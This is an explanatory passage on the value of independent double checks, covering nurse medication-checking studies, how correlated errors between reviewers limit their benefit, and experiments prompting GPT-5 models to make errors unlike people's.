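Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. There is little good evidence that this prevents mistakes. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies, only three of which were good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

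In practice, nurses rarely check doses separately. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes an observational study of more than 5,100 doses given in a children's hospital. The hospital's policy required independent checks for nearly 70% of them, but only about 1% received one. In 93% of checks, the nurses shared information while checking. Double-checking was not associated with fewer or less serious errors.

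In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 82 nurses in simulated wards. The nurses prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes with a second nurse who checked everything separately. The last column of the table is calculated from the first and shows what two nurses would catch if they failed independently and each tried as hard as when working alone.

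| Nurses | One nurse | Two nurses | Two independent nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Experienced pairs missed errors almost independently. Less experienced nurses gained nothing from a partner, and loafing seems to be part of the reason. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which implies that they caught about 58% as first checkers. A second nurse who caught about a fifth of the remaining errors would raise the pair's catch rate to only 67%.

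Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors "when working in pairs". This must refer to each nurse individually, because the pairs together caught more errors than single nurses did.

The separate checks took about five extra minutes for each set of medicines, and most nurses said they were not feasible on a busy ward. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. Westbrook would end mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She points to an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors or deaths over 40 months. That is good evidence that routine checks were adding little, but it doesn't show the same for separate checks.

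The opposing view is that hospitals should use double checks selectively and do them properly. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), which tested nurses in a simulated emergency. Single nurses caught 9% of dosing errors and 54% of wrong vials, while pairs caught 33% and 100%. The trial was small, but pairs caught more of both than they would be expected to if the two nurses missed errors independently (17% and 79%). Pairs still missed two-thirds of the dosing errors.

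### Using different methods or information

Two reviewers who use different methods can catch more errors together if some errors that are hard to see with each method are easier to see with the other. This is why a railway-code checker and a tester made a better pair than two checkers or two testers. Pairing AI models from different developers also tends to reduce the overlap in their mistakes, though sometimes only slightly. Giving a reviewer extra information can have a larger effect, because even a careful reviewer can't detect a misquotation without having seen the original.

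A specific instruction can change a reviewer's method with almost no extra effort. ECRI describes a simulation in which second nurses used a checklist to catch medicines meant for the wrong patient. They caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identity.

Instructions help only if the reviewer can recognise the error when they see it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have stopped 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and accepted it. With a better checklist, the nurses might have caught some of the other 15, but to catch these 14 they would probably have needed more knowledge or another source to compare against.

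Different methods can also share a hidden source of error. If one nurse calculates a child's dose by hand and another uses a calculator, they probably won't make the same arithmetical mistake. But if both take the child's weight from the same chart and that weight is wrong, they will get the same wrong dose.

Reducing the overlap between reviewers is useful only if each stays accurate enough, which rules out dividing the work completely. Suppose A looks only for mathematical errors, B looks only for citation errors, and the two types are equally common. If each catches 90% of the errors they look for and none of the others, each misses 55% overall and the pair misses 10%. Phi is extremely low, at −0.82, but the pair catches no more than a single reviewer who finds 90% of both types.

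### Prompting a model to err differently from people

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, tested whether instructions could make a model's errors negatively correlated with people's. The sign of the correlation matters in their theory because the person doesn't know how good the AI is. A second reviewer's errors don't usually need to be negatively correlated with the first's. C's phi with A was positive, and C still caught 68% of A's misses.

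Suppose a person estimates a quantity at 54 and an AI estimates it at 58. If the AI tends to make the same errors as the person but twice as large, the true value is probably about 50, and the person should move away from the AI's estimate. If the two tend to err in opposite directions, the true value is probably between 54 and 58, and a small step towards the AI's estimate will help. A person who has compared the AI's past estimates with the right answers knows which way to move, and can benefit from almost any new information the AI provides. Without that comparison, the person needs a rule that works for every level of quality the AI might plausibly have.

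Byun and Wilder first assume that errors follow a normal distribution and that the person wants to minimise the average squared error. Moving towards the AI's estimate is then guaranteed to help only if

covariance of the two errors < (1 − R²) × covariance of the AI's estimates with the truth

R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the person's estimates explain. To be safe, the person uses the highest plausible value for the left side and the lowest for the right. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the left side is at most zero, so the person only needs to know that the AI's estimates have some minimum positive relationship with the truth.

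If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be good enough to compensate, which is harder when the person is good. The covariance of the errors can be up to three-quarters of the AI's covariance with the truth when the person's R² is 0.25, but only up to a quarter when it is 0.75. Byun and Wilder show that negatively related errors also guarantee a benefit under weaker assumptions than normality.

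They tried seven kinds of instruction with GPT-5 on questions about future events, and five of them with GPT-5-mini on predicting the results of survey experiments. Newer models now outperform both. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a negative correlation. The table shows some of the correlations.

| Instruction | Future events | Survey results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.963 | 0.216 |
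| Predict people's error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Reason differently from your first attempt | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Reason differently from this person | 0.985 | not tested |
| Ignore the background information | 0.967 | not tested |
| Go against the typical forecast | 0.498 | −0.338 |

The successful instruction was to make an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. This raised the average squared error of GPT-5-mini's own predictions by 23%, but it made the model a better partner. Combining its predictions with people's reduced the error of people's calibrated predictions by 6.5%, compared with 2.7% for the ordinary request. C was a better partner than B for a similar reason, though its advantage was small.

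The results for future events are harder to trust. People's average squared error was 0.514 and GPT-5's was 0.451, but answering "50%" to every question would have scored 0.25 or better. Expert forecasters are unlikely to be that bad, so the forecasts and outcomes may have been matched incorrectly. That could also explain why the correlation was so high, and why going against the typical forecast cut GPT-5's error by more than half.

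A prompt that works on one topic might not work on another. Byun and Wilder learned how to weight people's and models' predictions on some topics and then applied those weights to a new one. For survey experiments on attitudes to immigration, the average squared error was about six times as high as with weights learned on that topic. For several other topics, using weights learned elsewhere made little difference.

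These experiments concern numerical predictions, so prompts might still help reviewers find different errors. Telling a reviewer exactly what to check worked better in the nurse simulation and in AI review of research papers than general requests to think differently did in these experiments.

### Talking after both verdicts are in

Blind review prevents copying, but it also stops reviewers from explaining a suspicion or correcting a misunderstanding. Mayer, Broß and Heck (2022), in *Expertise Determines Frequency and Accuracy of Contributions in Sequential Collaboration*, make a case for letting people see earlier work. On sites such as Wikipedia, each contributor can change an entry or leave it alone, and estimates made this way become more accurate along the chain. Mayer and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to change an entry when they know better and otherwise leave it alone.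 This depends on people recognising when they know better, and many of the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions did not.

Reviewers can get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by recording separate verdicts and then discussing any item that either of them flagged. The separate verdicts show what each reviewer would have caught alone, and the discussion can remove false alarms, as in the ScreenTrustCAD breast-screening trial.

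Discussion can't recover an error that both reviewers missed if neither has a reason to mention it. It can also lose errors that one reviewer caught, and this risk is greater when the reviewers are very different. A and C both miss 3.2% of errors, and exactly one of them flags another 23.6%. If discussion leads them to drop more than 29% of those correct flags, they will miss more errors than A alone. A and B disagree on only 7.2% of errors, so they could drop up to half of the correct flags raised by just one of them before doing worse than A. A team that chooses a very different second reviewer therefore needs a good way to settle disagreements.

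Some evidence suggests that talking helps. Hartshorn summarises a randomised trial of 1,680 patients in six French emergency departments, in which doctors regularly presented their cases to each other. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, this significantly reduced adverse events, mainly by reducing near misses. But the trial compared cross-checking with ordinary care, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better by writing down separate diagnoses first.

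Groups can also improve accuracy without talking. Blanchard et al. (2024), in *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting*, combined diagnoses that family doctors had made independently. The simulated groups of three to nine doctors were more accurate than individuals. Two doctors have no majority when they disagree, so a pair may need discussion or further tests more than a larger group does.

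A team can test whether its own discussions help by recording the reviewers' verdicts before and after each one, then finding the true answers for a random sample of the items on which the reviewers first disagreed. If the discussions mostly remove false alarms, they are worth the time. If they often remove correct flags, the team should resolve disagreements with another test or a third judge instead.
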